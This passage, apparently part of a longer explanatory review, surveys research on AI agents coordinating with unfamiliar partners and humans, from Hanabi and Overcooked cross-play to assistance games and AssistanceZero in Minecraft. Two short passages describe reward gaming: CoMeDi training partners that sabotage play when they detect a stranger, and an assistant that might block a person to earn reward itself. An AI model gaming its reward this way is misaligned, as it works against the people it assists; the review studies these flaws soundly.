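| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 |

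Practising in more situations still helps in most of these kitchens, but it is no longer enough. In the two "test-time" kitchens, the players have to work out a convention during the game. The three methods in the table don't train agents to do that, and all score below zero there. In November 2026, coding agents (language models that write a policy as a program) beat all of these cross-play scores.

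Yokai is a card game in which players peek at face-down cards and move them around until the colours are grouped together. Constantin Ruhdorfer and colleagues turned it into a benchmark. In the easiest version, with nine cards and perfect memory, the scores were:

| Method | With itself | With other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| High entropy bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 |
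| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Other-play had the lowest cross-play score of the three specialised methods in Hanabi but the highest in Yokai, although its lead over the entropy bonus in Yokai is within the margin of error. Forkel and colleagues found that an entropy bonus large enough to close the gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai also prevents agents from learning the game. In the version where players had to remember the cards themselves, other-play scored 0, while people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

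The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), or AH2AC2, returns to Hanabi but pairs agents with proxy humans instead of copies of themselves. Its organisers trained the proxies on more than 147,000 games between people, and score each entry by how well it plays with the proxies and how well it predicts human moves. With this much data, the proxies should be better than the Overcooked clones, which were trained on a few dozen games. The organisers acknowledge that only direct play with people can validate the proxies.

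### What agreement between seeds can show

Except in the tests with people or proxies, the cross-play scores here come from pairing agents trained in separate runs of one method, often differing only in random seed. Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for working with an unfamiliar partner. If agents trained by the same method can't work together, there is little reason to expect them to work with a stranger. But they may score well together because they share a convention that no other partner uses. For example, a programmer could write "blue means play the first card from the left" into every run, and the agents would agree perfectly.

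Something similar happened with other-play, whose agents consistently learned to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card. In Hu and colleagues' tests, they scored 21.77 with each other but 4.05 with an agent trained to favour colour hints. They beat the k-level agents by more than four points in cross-play but lost to them by more than four when each was paired with the human clone. The self-play agent that averaged 9.15 with members of the board game club had scored 20.99 with agents trained with the same program from other seeds.

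Agents might also share habits because they were trained with the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the number of network layers and the learning rate schedule. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so the details hardly mattered. The test covers one game and one method, and a single team made all the versions. It suggests that agreement between seeds predicts agreement between separate implementations of the same method, but it doesn't show that either predicts success with a person.

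Many serious Hanabi players use arbitrary conventions. They learn a published set, such as the H-Group community's, before they play together. An agent that reasons only from the rules of the game cannot know which conventions these players have agreed on, however consistent the results of its training runs are.

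## Training with many partners and many environments, 2021 onward

Other-play and its successors try to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions. The opposite approach is to have an agent practise with partners who follow many different conventions, so that it learns to fit in with whichever one it meets. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple way to do this, called fictitious co-play:

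1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Keep three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it reached half of its final score, and one from the end.
3. Freeze all 96 copies, so that they learn nothing more.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96.

The new agent's objective is its average return over the pool:

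(1/N) Σ_i J(π, π_i)

where π is the agent's policy, π_i is the policy of partner i, and N is the number of partners. The different seeds supply different conventions, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise round the Coordination Ring kitchen in Overcooked. The unfinished copies supply partners of different skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to what a partner has done earlier in the game without a hand-made list of types.

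The unfinished copies turned out to be essential. Strouse and colleagues tested agents in the five Overcooked kitchens with a clone of human players, with unfamiliar self-play agents, and with agents that had not been trained at all. The table gives the average number of soups delivered:

| Training pool | With the human clone | With self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of each partner | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
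| Finished copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished copies only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

One reason may be that people spend much of the game standing still. Fully trained agents rarely do that, so an agent trained only with them hasn't learned how to respond. Adding more partners helped less. With the human clone, Strouse and colleagues found that deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

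### Was human data necessary?

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. Fictitious co-play delivered more soups than self-play, than a population of 32 agents that trained together, and than an agent trained with a clone of human players (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). Like the participants, it used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

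In 2019, Carroll and colleagues expected human data to bring significant improvements, and their human-aware agent beat agents trained without such data. Strouse and colleagues confirmed that training with a clone of human players was better than self-play, but they also showed that an agent could do even better without learning from any human games. They suspect that the population in the 2019 study did badly because it had only three members.

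Human data may still be useful for training, despite the study's results. The clone-trained agent practised with only one clone, built from half of the data from five recorded games per kitchen, while the other agent had 96 partners. An agent trained with a varied pool of clones might have done better than either, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They also used the human clone to help choose which agents to test with people.

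### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious co-play leaves it to chance which conventions the partners learn. Later methods change what the partners are trying to achieve.

Maximum entropy population-based training, or MEP, pays partners for doing what the rest of the pool seldom does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a bonus of the same kind:

bonus for action a = −log π̄(a | s)

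where π̄ is the average of all the policies in the pool. If three of four partners go clockwise and the fourth goes anticlockwise, the bonus is 0.29 for clockwise and 1.39 for anticlockwise. Averaged over the pool, the bonus equals the entropy of π̄. This differs from the entropy bonus in Hanabi, which makes each agent less predictable. Here, half the partners can always go clockwise and the other half always anticlockwise, and the pool still earns the highest possible bonus. When MEP trains the final agent, it also draws more often the partners with whom the agent does badly.

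However, an unusual action is not necessarily part of a new strategy. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PopGen* that two cooks may take different paths through the kitchen even though both only carry onions.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* found a more serious gap in fictitious co-play. In a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, every partner the method produced made onion soup. When the resulting agent met a partner who used only tomatoes, it kept adding onions to the pot, and the mixed soups were worth nothing.

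The paper's remedy, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂)

Here φ records events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w is a list of randomly chosen weights. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will make tomato soup even when onion soup would earn the team more. Many lists of weights lead to the same behaviour, so the method keeps only partners that differ in how often they cause each event. The final agent then trains with these partners to maximise the game's ordinary reward.

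The paper proves that some hidden reward can explain any fixed way of playing. This is a weak guarantee because, as Ng and Russell had found, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The pool's coverage in practice depends on which events the designers chose to record. The proof also does not apply to people who adapt to the agent during the game. Even so, HSP agents earned more reward with real people than the comparison methods did, and participants rated them the most assistive.

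### Incompatible partners and imagined ones

CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), looks directly for conventions that clash. It adds partners one at a time, and each new partner maximises

J(π, π) − α J(π, π_i) + β × (score in mixed play)

The first term rewards the new partner for playing well with its own copy, and the second penalises it for playing well with a partner π_i that is already in the pool. These two terms alone allow self-sabotage. The new partner can detect that it is playing with someone else when it sees a move its copy would never make, and then stop cooking. This lowers the second score without producing a new convention.

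Mixed play removes the incentive to fail. A game starts with moves taken partly from the new partner's play with a copy of itself and partly from its play with the other partner. The new partner then continues with its copy and is rewarded for doing well, so an unfamiliar move early in the game no longer signals that it will be rewarded for failing.

In an Overcooked user study, people scored higher on average with a CoMeDi agent than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). The participants followed a variety of conventions, and the convention that ordinary self-play finds worked well in only half of the convention-specific situations.

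Liang and colleagues instead generate new partners from recorded games. Their method, GAMMA, trains a neural network to summarise a player's behaviour as a short list of numbers, z, and to reproduce the player's actions from that list. A new z gives a new partner, and the final agent maximises

E_z[ J(π, π_z) ]

The recorded players can be simulated agents, people, or both. If there are only a few human games, the network can be trained on simulated agents first and then adjusted using the human games. It can produce partners whose play falls between that of the recorded players, but it is unlikely to produce one who uses tomatoes if no recorded player did.

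### A good average can hide a useless partnership

An agent trained with a varied pool of partners may still work badly with some of them if training maximizes the average score across the pool. For example, an agent that scores 100 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth averages 90, so it ranks above an agent that scores 85 with all ten.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call this problem cooperative incompatibility. Their method, COLE, adds new strategies to the pool in rounds. Each round, it estimates how well each strategy cooperates with the others, then trains the next one mainly on the combinations that work badly. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred the COLE agent to the other agents tested on several measures, including how well they and the agent worked together.

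### Blocking a partner's usual route

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by giving partners situations to avoid. A partner's reward becomes

R − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

where s′ is the next state, s̃ is a blocked state, and the sum runs over all the blocked states. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A partner loses more reward the closer it comes to a blocked state, so if the usual way round the kitchen leads through one, it learns another way. The partner knows what is blocked, but the agent in training doesn't. The agent plays half its games with such partners and half with copies of itself, and earns the ordinary reward in both.

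If the method blocked the state where a cook picks up a plate, it would produce a partner who can't serve soup. To avoid this, it estimates how much value the team loses when each state is blocked. It then applies the Boltzmann formula again, choosing each state to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). Because β rises from 0 to 1 during training, the method blocks any state at first and later avoids the essential ones.

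In one test, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they can share out in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious co-play reached 236 in the second case, and state blocking reached 957. The results in four Overcooked kitchens, again for agents from separate runs of the same method, were:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | MEP | GAMMA | State blocking |
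|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 74 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 142 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 182 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 129 | 160 |

State blocking also came first in all five standard kitchens when 40 people played with the agents. Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment but used the published implementations of the other methods, which probably widened state blocking's lead. More surprisingly, fictitious co-play beat both MEP and GAMMA in every row, although their designers meant them to improve on it.

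### Steering towards what worked before

Sheng and Paleja argue that no pool of training partners can cover all human behaviour, so they try to make a limited pool more useful. While training the pool, they give agents a bonus for unusual actions and an influence bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to take an important next step soon. For example, putting an onion on the counter may lead the teammate to carry it to the pot.

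A second network then learns to recognise which team in the pool the current game most resembles. If p_t(m) is the probability it gives to team m at time t, and S(m) is that team's usual score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current game is

Q_t = Σ_m p_t(m) S(m)

The agent receives extra reward when Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the team playing a game is equally likely to be one that scores 0.4 or one that scores 0.8, so Q is 0.6. If a few moves later the probability that it is the better team has risen to 75 per cent, Q is 0.7, and the agent receives a bonus proportional to the 0.1 increase.

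Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people. Ten played alone with the agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with the agent as a third cook. In a two-player kitchen where onions have to pass through several hands or counters before they reach a pot, teams with the new agent averaged 251, against 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. The agent also did significantly better than both in one three-player kitchen, but not in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. The method can only steer people towards patterns that the simulated teams discovered, and people may prefer to work differently.

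### Partners written by a language model

PopGen, a system by Teiletche and colleagues, builds training partners from written descriptions. It prompts a language model for many ways of playing, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot, then keeps the most plausible ones and has the model write each as a short program. A second model uses screenshots of the running program to check whether it behaves as described, and an adviser model suggests corrections. The final agent then trains with the finished programs as partners.

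The researchers tested this agent with scripted partners rather than people, and wrote the scripts beforehand without a language model. In Overcooked, its average score with its least suitable partner was 31, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, 2 for MEP and 0 for fictitious co-play. This score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45.

In the same study, fictitious co-play failed because nearly all of its training partners had specialised in fetching onions, so the final agent had never needed to fetch any. When it met a partner who preferred to serve the soup, nobody filled the pot. Agents trained with only one or two distinct PopGen partners had the same problem and scored about 0 with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply.

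### Nobody knows who is missing

Such a gap is easy to see once someone thinks to test for it. Designers can vary the seeds, the private rewards or the written descriptions, but a real person may differ from every partner in the pool in some other way. Strouse and colleagues warn that complicated games may need unrealistically large pools, and that choosing partners by hand introduces the researchers' biases.

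A pool whose partners disagree more does not necessarily produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in several pools disagreed about what to do in the same situation, with 0 meaning complete agreement. CoMeDi's pool scored 0.43, MEP's 0.34 and fictitious co-play's 0.31. Zhang and colleagues' own pool had the lowest overall score, 0.30, but produced the agent that did best with people, though that agent had other advantages. An overall score can also hide partners that are almost identical, such as two of MEP's in one kitchen, which had a score of 0.005.

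Evaluation has the same weakness, because somebody also has to choose the test partners. Agents from other runs of the same method may share its gaps, and scripted partners cover only what their designers imagined. *ZSC-Eval* (2024), a toolkit for testing such agents, trains its test partners to favour particular behaviours. It compares an agent's score with that of a best response to the same partner, so that the agent is not penalised for having a weak partner. However, the toolkit's designers still decide which behaviours to include.

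### One partner, many kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent in many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with no partner variety at all. Their agent plays only with its own copy, and maximises

E_m[ J(π, π; m) ]

where m is a randomly generated environment.

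The first experiment used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different green squares. In a fixed layout, one self-play run may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another may learn the reverse. Fictitious co-play learns to take whichever square the partner leaves, but it fails when the squares move. An agent trained with randomly placed squares cannot rely on such a rule, so it has to look at where the squares and its partner are. With unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, it scored 0.93, close to the 0.955 that a perfect responder would get.

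For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that keeps the walls of the five standard kitchens and randomly places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained an agent on generated kitchens, leaving out the five originals, and compared it with two other methods in the originals and in 100 new kitchens. Fictitious co-play scored zero every time in the new kitchens, as did E3T, which mixes random moves into the partner's play and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions. The agent trained in many kitchens worked with unfamiliar partners in both sets. On average, it beat the other two methods even in the original kitchens, where those methods had trained.

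This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar situations cause most of the difficulty in Overcooked. An agent that has cooked in millions of kitchens has probably faced most of the situations a stranger could put it in. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. When Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the many-kitchens agent narrowly beat fictitious co-play in Coordination Ring, 175 to 166, but lost in the other three kitchens in their table, including Counter Circuit, 52 to 107. Jha and colleagues had trained fictitious co-play for 3 billion steps and Kang and colleagues for 30 million, so the ranking may depend on training choices such as the number of steps.

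Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring. The many-kitchens agent scored significantly higher with them than fictitious co-play did, although it had never seen either kitchen. E3T, which had trained in both, scored higher still. Participants still gave better ratings to the many-kitchens agent, and a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen beat E3T significantly. The many-kitchens agent bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues think it gives way and follows people's lead even when their plan is a poor one, which makes it pleasant to work with but means the team makes somewhat less soup.

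### Varying partners and kitchens together

Varying both partners and environments failed at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner moves to training in many kitchens, the average score with unfamiliar partners in the five original kitchens dropped from 131 to 28. They suggest that so much variation needs larger networks and longer training.

Zhang and colleagues later succeeded by training in two stages. They first trained self-play agents across generated kitchens. They then made a pool from early, middle and late copies of six of these agents, and trained a new agent with that pool, again in generated kitchens. Its objective is

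E_{m,i}[ J(π, π_i; m) ] − λ E[ −log p(s′ | h, a) ]

The first part is the average return over kitchens m and partners i. In the second part, p is the probability that the agent's network gave to the actual next state, s′, based on everything it had seen, h, and its own action, a. The agent therefore loses more reward the less likely it considered that state, and λ scales this penalty. To predict that the pot will soon hold one more onion, the network has to predict that the partner is about to add one. Without this prediction task, agents from separate training runs scored clearly lower when paired with each other.

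The need to train with different partners was clearest in a foraging game in which Zhang and colleagues placed two goals at random and rewarded two agents only if both went to the same goal. An agent trained by self-play in many layouts handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner. When the partner was also new, the agent scored only about half as much as one trained with a pool of partners.

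A likely reason is that some conventions work in every layout. "Red goes up" fails once the squares move, but a rule such as "take the goal further to the left" works almost anywhere, so an agent can keep following it when the goals move. Jha and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they added a second pair of equally good squares and their agent's score with strangers in the fixed layout fell from 0.93 to 0.40. Conventions also survived in Overcooked. Although all of Zhang and colleagues' self-play agents had trained in many kitchens, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise in the same corner of Coordination Ring.

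The new agent scored highest with unfamiliar partners, both in the five original kitchens and in 100 kitchens it had not seen in training. It also scored highest with human clones. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and the earlier many-kitchens agent. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

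The researchers could tell from the agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy, more reliably as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot and left the rest to the partner. With a weak partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

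The study did not include state blocking, and it left out E3T, which had outscored the many-kitchens agent when paired with people in 2025. The generated kitchens also have much in common, since they reuse the walls of the original five and keep the same recipe and reward. An agent in a new kitchen therefore has to find the onions but does not have to infer the team's goal, which is always to make soup.

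## Helping with goals drawn from a very large set, 2020 to 2026

In assistance games, unlike in Overcooked, an agent must infer the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work on these games had fewer than 20 possible goals. A household helper, however, may face an unfamiliar home, a person with their own plans, and more possible goals than anyone could list.

### One demonstration, then a new apartment

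Alice and Bob's dinner table task is one of 1,211 that Puig and colleagues built. The tasks cover five activities, including washing dishes and putting away groceries. Each goal combines two to eight facts of 30 possible kinds, and Bob is tested on combinations he did not see in training. Bob and Alice fail if they have not finished after 250 steps.

Bob learned to infer goals from demonstrations labelled with the correct goal. Given a new demonstration, a neural network estimated how many objects of each kind Alice wanted in each place. It found 96 per cent of the facts in her goal, and 85 per cent of the facts it predicted were correct. Both figures rose to 99 per cent when the network received a record of Alice's actions instead of the changing scene. But when a goal mixed two activities, the figures fell to 64 and 68 per cent, because the network had learned which facts usually go together.

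The best helpers used a planner to turn the inferred goal into actions. A helper that learned everything by reinforcement learning picked up the right objects but failed to put them in the right place, and it did no better than a helper that moved at random. The random helper was occasionally useful, because when it opened a cupboard Alice could see inside.

A capable helper hindered its partner when it had the wrong goal. When Puig and colleagues gave the planner random goals, Bob often undid Alice's work, and the two came into conflict in 40 per cent of the tasks. Even with inferred goals, Bob's help made Alice less likely to finish tasks that mixed two activities. She finished 95.4 per cent of them alone and 88.6 per cent with Bob, although they were about a fifth faster together.

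Twelve people then took Alice's place in 90 trials. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated Alice, and people's ratings matched the scores. But the helper with random goals hindered the real people less than it had hindered the simulated Alice. People noticed that it was working against them and finished other parts of the task first, while the simulated Alice kept fighting over the same object.

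Bob could also have noticed the conflict. If Alice puts back something he has just moved, he has probably misread her goal. *NOPA* (2023) therefore drops the demonstration and makes the helper infer which objects Alice needs, how many, and where they go while it helps. *MindZero* keeps NOPA's planner, which accounts for uncertainty about the goal, and trains a new model to infer the goal.

### Adding what the person says

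People also make requests, often vague ones. In *HandMeThat*, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2022) created 10,000 episodes in which a robot watches a simulated person work and then receives a request such as "bring me that". The person has one of more than 300,000 possible goals, and a typical scene has over 200 movable objects. The table gives success rates at four levels of difficulty. The network learned by imitating expert solutions. Like the people in the third column, it could see only the objects near it.

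| What the robot needs to understand the request | People who see every object | People who see only nearby objects | Imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words | 92% | 76% | 25.5% |
| The words and the person's goal | 80% | 52% | 10.4% |
| Also why the person chose those words | 36% | 20% | 3.9% |
| More information than it has | 16% | 8% | 5.3% |

An agent trained by reinforcement learning never succeeded. It received a reward only for completing a request, and random exploration almost never led to one.

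These scores reflect more than goal inference. When Wan and colleagues gave the network the exact request in logical form, it still succeeded no more than 22 per cent of the time. Some of the third-level tasks are also impossible, because the simulated person chooses words as if the robot already knew the goal. The figures for people come from only 25 episodes per level.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, extended the belief update to cover words. Their assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned steps. The update is roughly

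new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(action | θ) × P(words | θ)

CLIPS gets the probability of the action from a Boltzmann-rational planner. To get the probability of the words, it lists requests that would fit the plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person would be to phrase each request in those words. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first. If the person's action is twice as likely under the first goal, and their words are three times as likely, the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of the first goal, a probability of 86 per cent.

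In one test, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The request doesn't specify a number, but the plates suggest three of each.

CLIPS leaves its own actions out when it updates its estimate of the person's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet moved might treat its inaction as part of the person's plan and conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

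Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys and locked doors, and on 25 household problems. In the puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when using both words and actions, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from actions alone. The household figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. A hundred people judged the same puzzles, and their average ratings of the possible goals correlated closely with those of CLIPS (r = 0.93). GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, gave the true goal only 0.29, but much stronger models have since replaced it.

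CLIPS checks every possible goal, which was feasible because the puzzles had 4 goals and the household problems had 6 to 12. It also never acts just to learn more about the goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) addresses both limits. Its robot infers the goal from a person's actions and words without a fixed list of goals, and asks a question when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption.

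### When the leader's goal changes

*ColorGrid* (2025) tests whether an assistant can learn to infer goals from reward alone. A leader and a follower move around a grid scattered with blocks of three colours. Only the leader knows which colour currently earns points, and that colour changes about every 48 steps on average. Both receive the reward for every block either collects, so the follower should watch what the leader picks up and collect other blocks of the same colour.

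The researchers used a standard method in which each agent learns separately by trial and error. What the follower learned depended on the rewards:

| Reward for the right colour | Reward for a wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
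| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

In the last case, collecting blocks gains points on average only if the follower picks the right colour more than half the time, and a random guess is right a third of the time. Until the follower can read the leader's behaviour fairly well, its attempts to help lose points on average, so it stops trying and never gets the practice it needs. When the right colour earns 2 points, guessing even slightly better than chance is enough to gain points.

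A simple program that heads for the colour the leader last collected beat all of these followers. The researchers trained each follower with only one random seed, but other results also suggest a problem with the training method. Even when both agents knew the right colour, they learned to avoid blocks unless the penalty for mistakes started at zero and rose gradually. Keeping the goal fixed made little difference to the follower's reward, so the changing goal cannot be the only obstacle.

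Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, had more success by separating inference from action. Their STUN agents first train with simulated partners that have many different rewards. They learn a single policy that takes the partner's reward as an input, so they need no further training once they have estimated it. To estimate an unfamiliar partner's reward, an agent compares the partner's behaviour with recordings of partners whose rewards are known. The closer the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that reward.

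Planning for the most probable reward can provably lead to the wrong policy, so the agent should instead use a reward estimate that is right on average. If a partner's weight on safety is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the agent should plan for the average weight, 0.4, rather than the most probable one, 0.

On one map from the video game StarCraft, STUN and other agents each played with 11 kinds of partner, and scores were set so that the best agent for each partner got 100 points. STUN averaged 98.9 points, and agents with a fixed aggressive style came next with 88.7. All the partners were simulated, and their hidden rewards in StarCraft combined two aims, keeping their own side healthy and damaging the enemy. A few numbers are enough to describe such a reward, but they would not be enough to describe a goal such as the design of a house.

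### A house with a hidden blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. The building site measures 11 by 10 by 10 spaces, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. At each step, each player can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. The assistant has over 20,000 actions to choose from, though most are impossible at any given moment.

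The blueprints come from houses that people designed in an earlier study, and the test houses do not appear in training. The houses have a lot in common, so the assistant can make good guesses about a new one. It can dig out a foundation without knowing much about the house, but the final decorations depend on the person's design.

If d is the smallest number of blocks that the players must still place or break, the shared reward for a step is

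R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and θ is the blueprint. Placing a correct block earns 1 point, and placing a block where the house should have none loses 1.

The researchers first replaced the person with a fixed model and trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that tries out actions and makes those that lead to more reward more likely. An agent trained with PPO could learn to build a house from a blueprint it could see, but it learned to build almost nothing when the blueprint was hidden.

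As in *ColorGrid*, the clearest lesson early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points. Learning which actions helped was harder, because the reward includes points from the person's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Games can last 1,500 steps, which adds to the difficulty.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, with an extra signal for choosing the right kind of block, helped slightly. But the researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. The table gives averages for 1,000 test games, where "actions" counts only blocks placed or broken:

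| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Planning with a predicted goal and a predicted person

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can calculate what each move leads to. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict the person's actions and the reward.

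It uses one neural network with a memory of the game so far and four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The goal head gives the probability of each kind of block in each space of the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The goal head makes the huge number of goals manageable by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 spaces, or 11,000 in total, instead of one for each of 10^400 houses. This is enough to value the next block, because each block adds to the reward separately. If the predicted chance is 70 per cent that a space should hold a plank and 30 per cent that it should be empty, placing a plank is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance of a plank is only 40 per cent, placing one is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2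 points, and the assistant does better to leave the space empty.

To choose an action, the assistant explores a tree of possible futures. During training, it repeats these steps 100 times before each move:

1. Starting from the present, choose the assistant's action with the highest score in the formula below.
2. Draw an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. Work out the next state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
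4. Continue in the same way until the search reaches a situation it has not visited before, and ask the value head how good it is.
5. Update the estimated value of every assistant action along the way.

The score in the first step is

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where h is the history of the game, Q is the average result of action a in the search so far, and π is the policy head's probability for it. N(h) counts all the actions tried from this point, and N(h, a) counts the times the search tried this one. The second part of the score favours actions that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c controls its size. The more often the search chose an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it.

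When the search simulates an action by the person, the goal head's predictions also change. For example, if the person places a window on one side of the door, the goal head may assign a higher probability to a second window on the other side. The search can therefore account for what the assistant would learn by watching the person.

After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss with five terms, averaged over the time steps:

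L = λ₁ D(search, π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ D(p, p_old) − λ₅ log p(a_H | h)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The terms do the following:

1. The first trains the policy head to choose the actions that the search preferred, so that it makes better suggestions next time.
2. The second trains the value head by comparing its estimate V with G, the discounted reward that the players went on to earn.
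3. The third trains the goal head to give the true blueprint a high probability. The blueprint is available during training, although the assistant cannot see it while playing.
4. The fourth keeps the goal head's predictions p close to p_old, the ones it made when the game took place. Without this term, the goal head fits the latest houses too closely.
5. The fifth trains the human-action head to predict a_H, the action the person actually took.

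The weights λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and λ₅ are 1, 0.01, 3 and 1, and λ₄ rises from 0 to 30 during training. In a smaller test, removing the fourth term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25 to 18 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. Removing the network's memory reduced the share to about zero.

Search helps AssistanceZero by giving its policy head better examples to learn from during training. After training, AssistanceZero did just as well using only the policy head, with search turned off, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during the game.

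### Choosing a model of the builder

An assistant that works well with a simulated person may not work well with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior. Two used the reward to learn to build quickly, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three were clones of people's recorded play, one trained on games people played alone, one on games with a human helper, and one on both. The last three each added planning to one of these clones, using a method called piKL.

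In piKL, the clone replaces the policy head in a tree search aimed at earning reward. The constant c sets how closely the model follows the clone. With a low c, the model builds faster than people do, and with a high c it predicts their actions slightly better but builds too slowly. The researchers chose a value in between.

The table compares the models with people building alone. For the clone and piKL, it shows the versions trained on all the games.

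| Model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicts single actions best, but its small mistakes lead it into situations that its training data didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Planning lets it recover. The piKL model predicts people's actions almost as well as the clone and builds at about the same speed as people.

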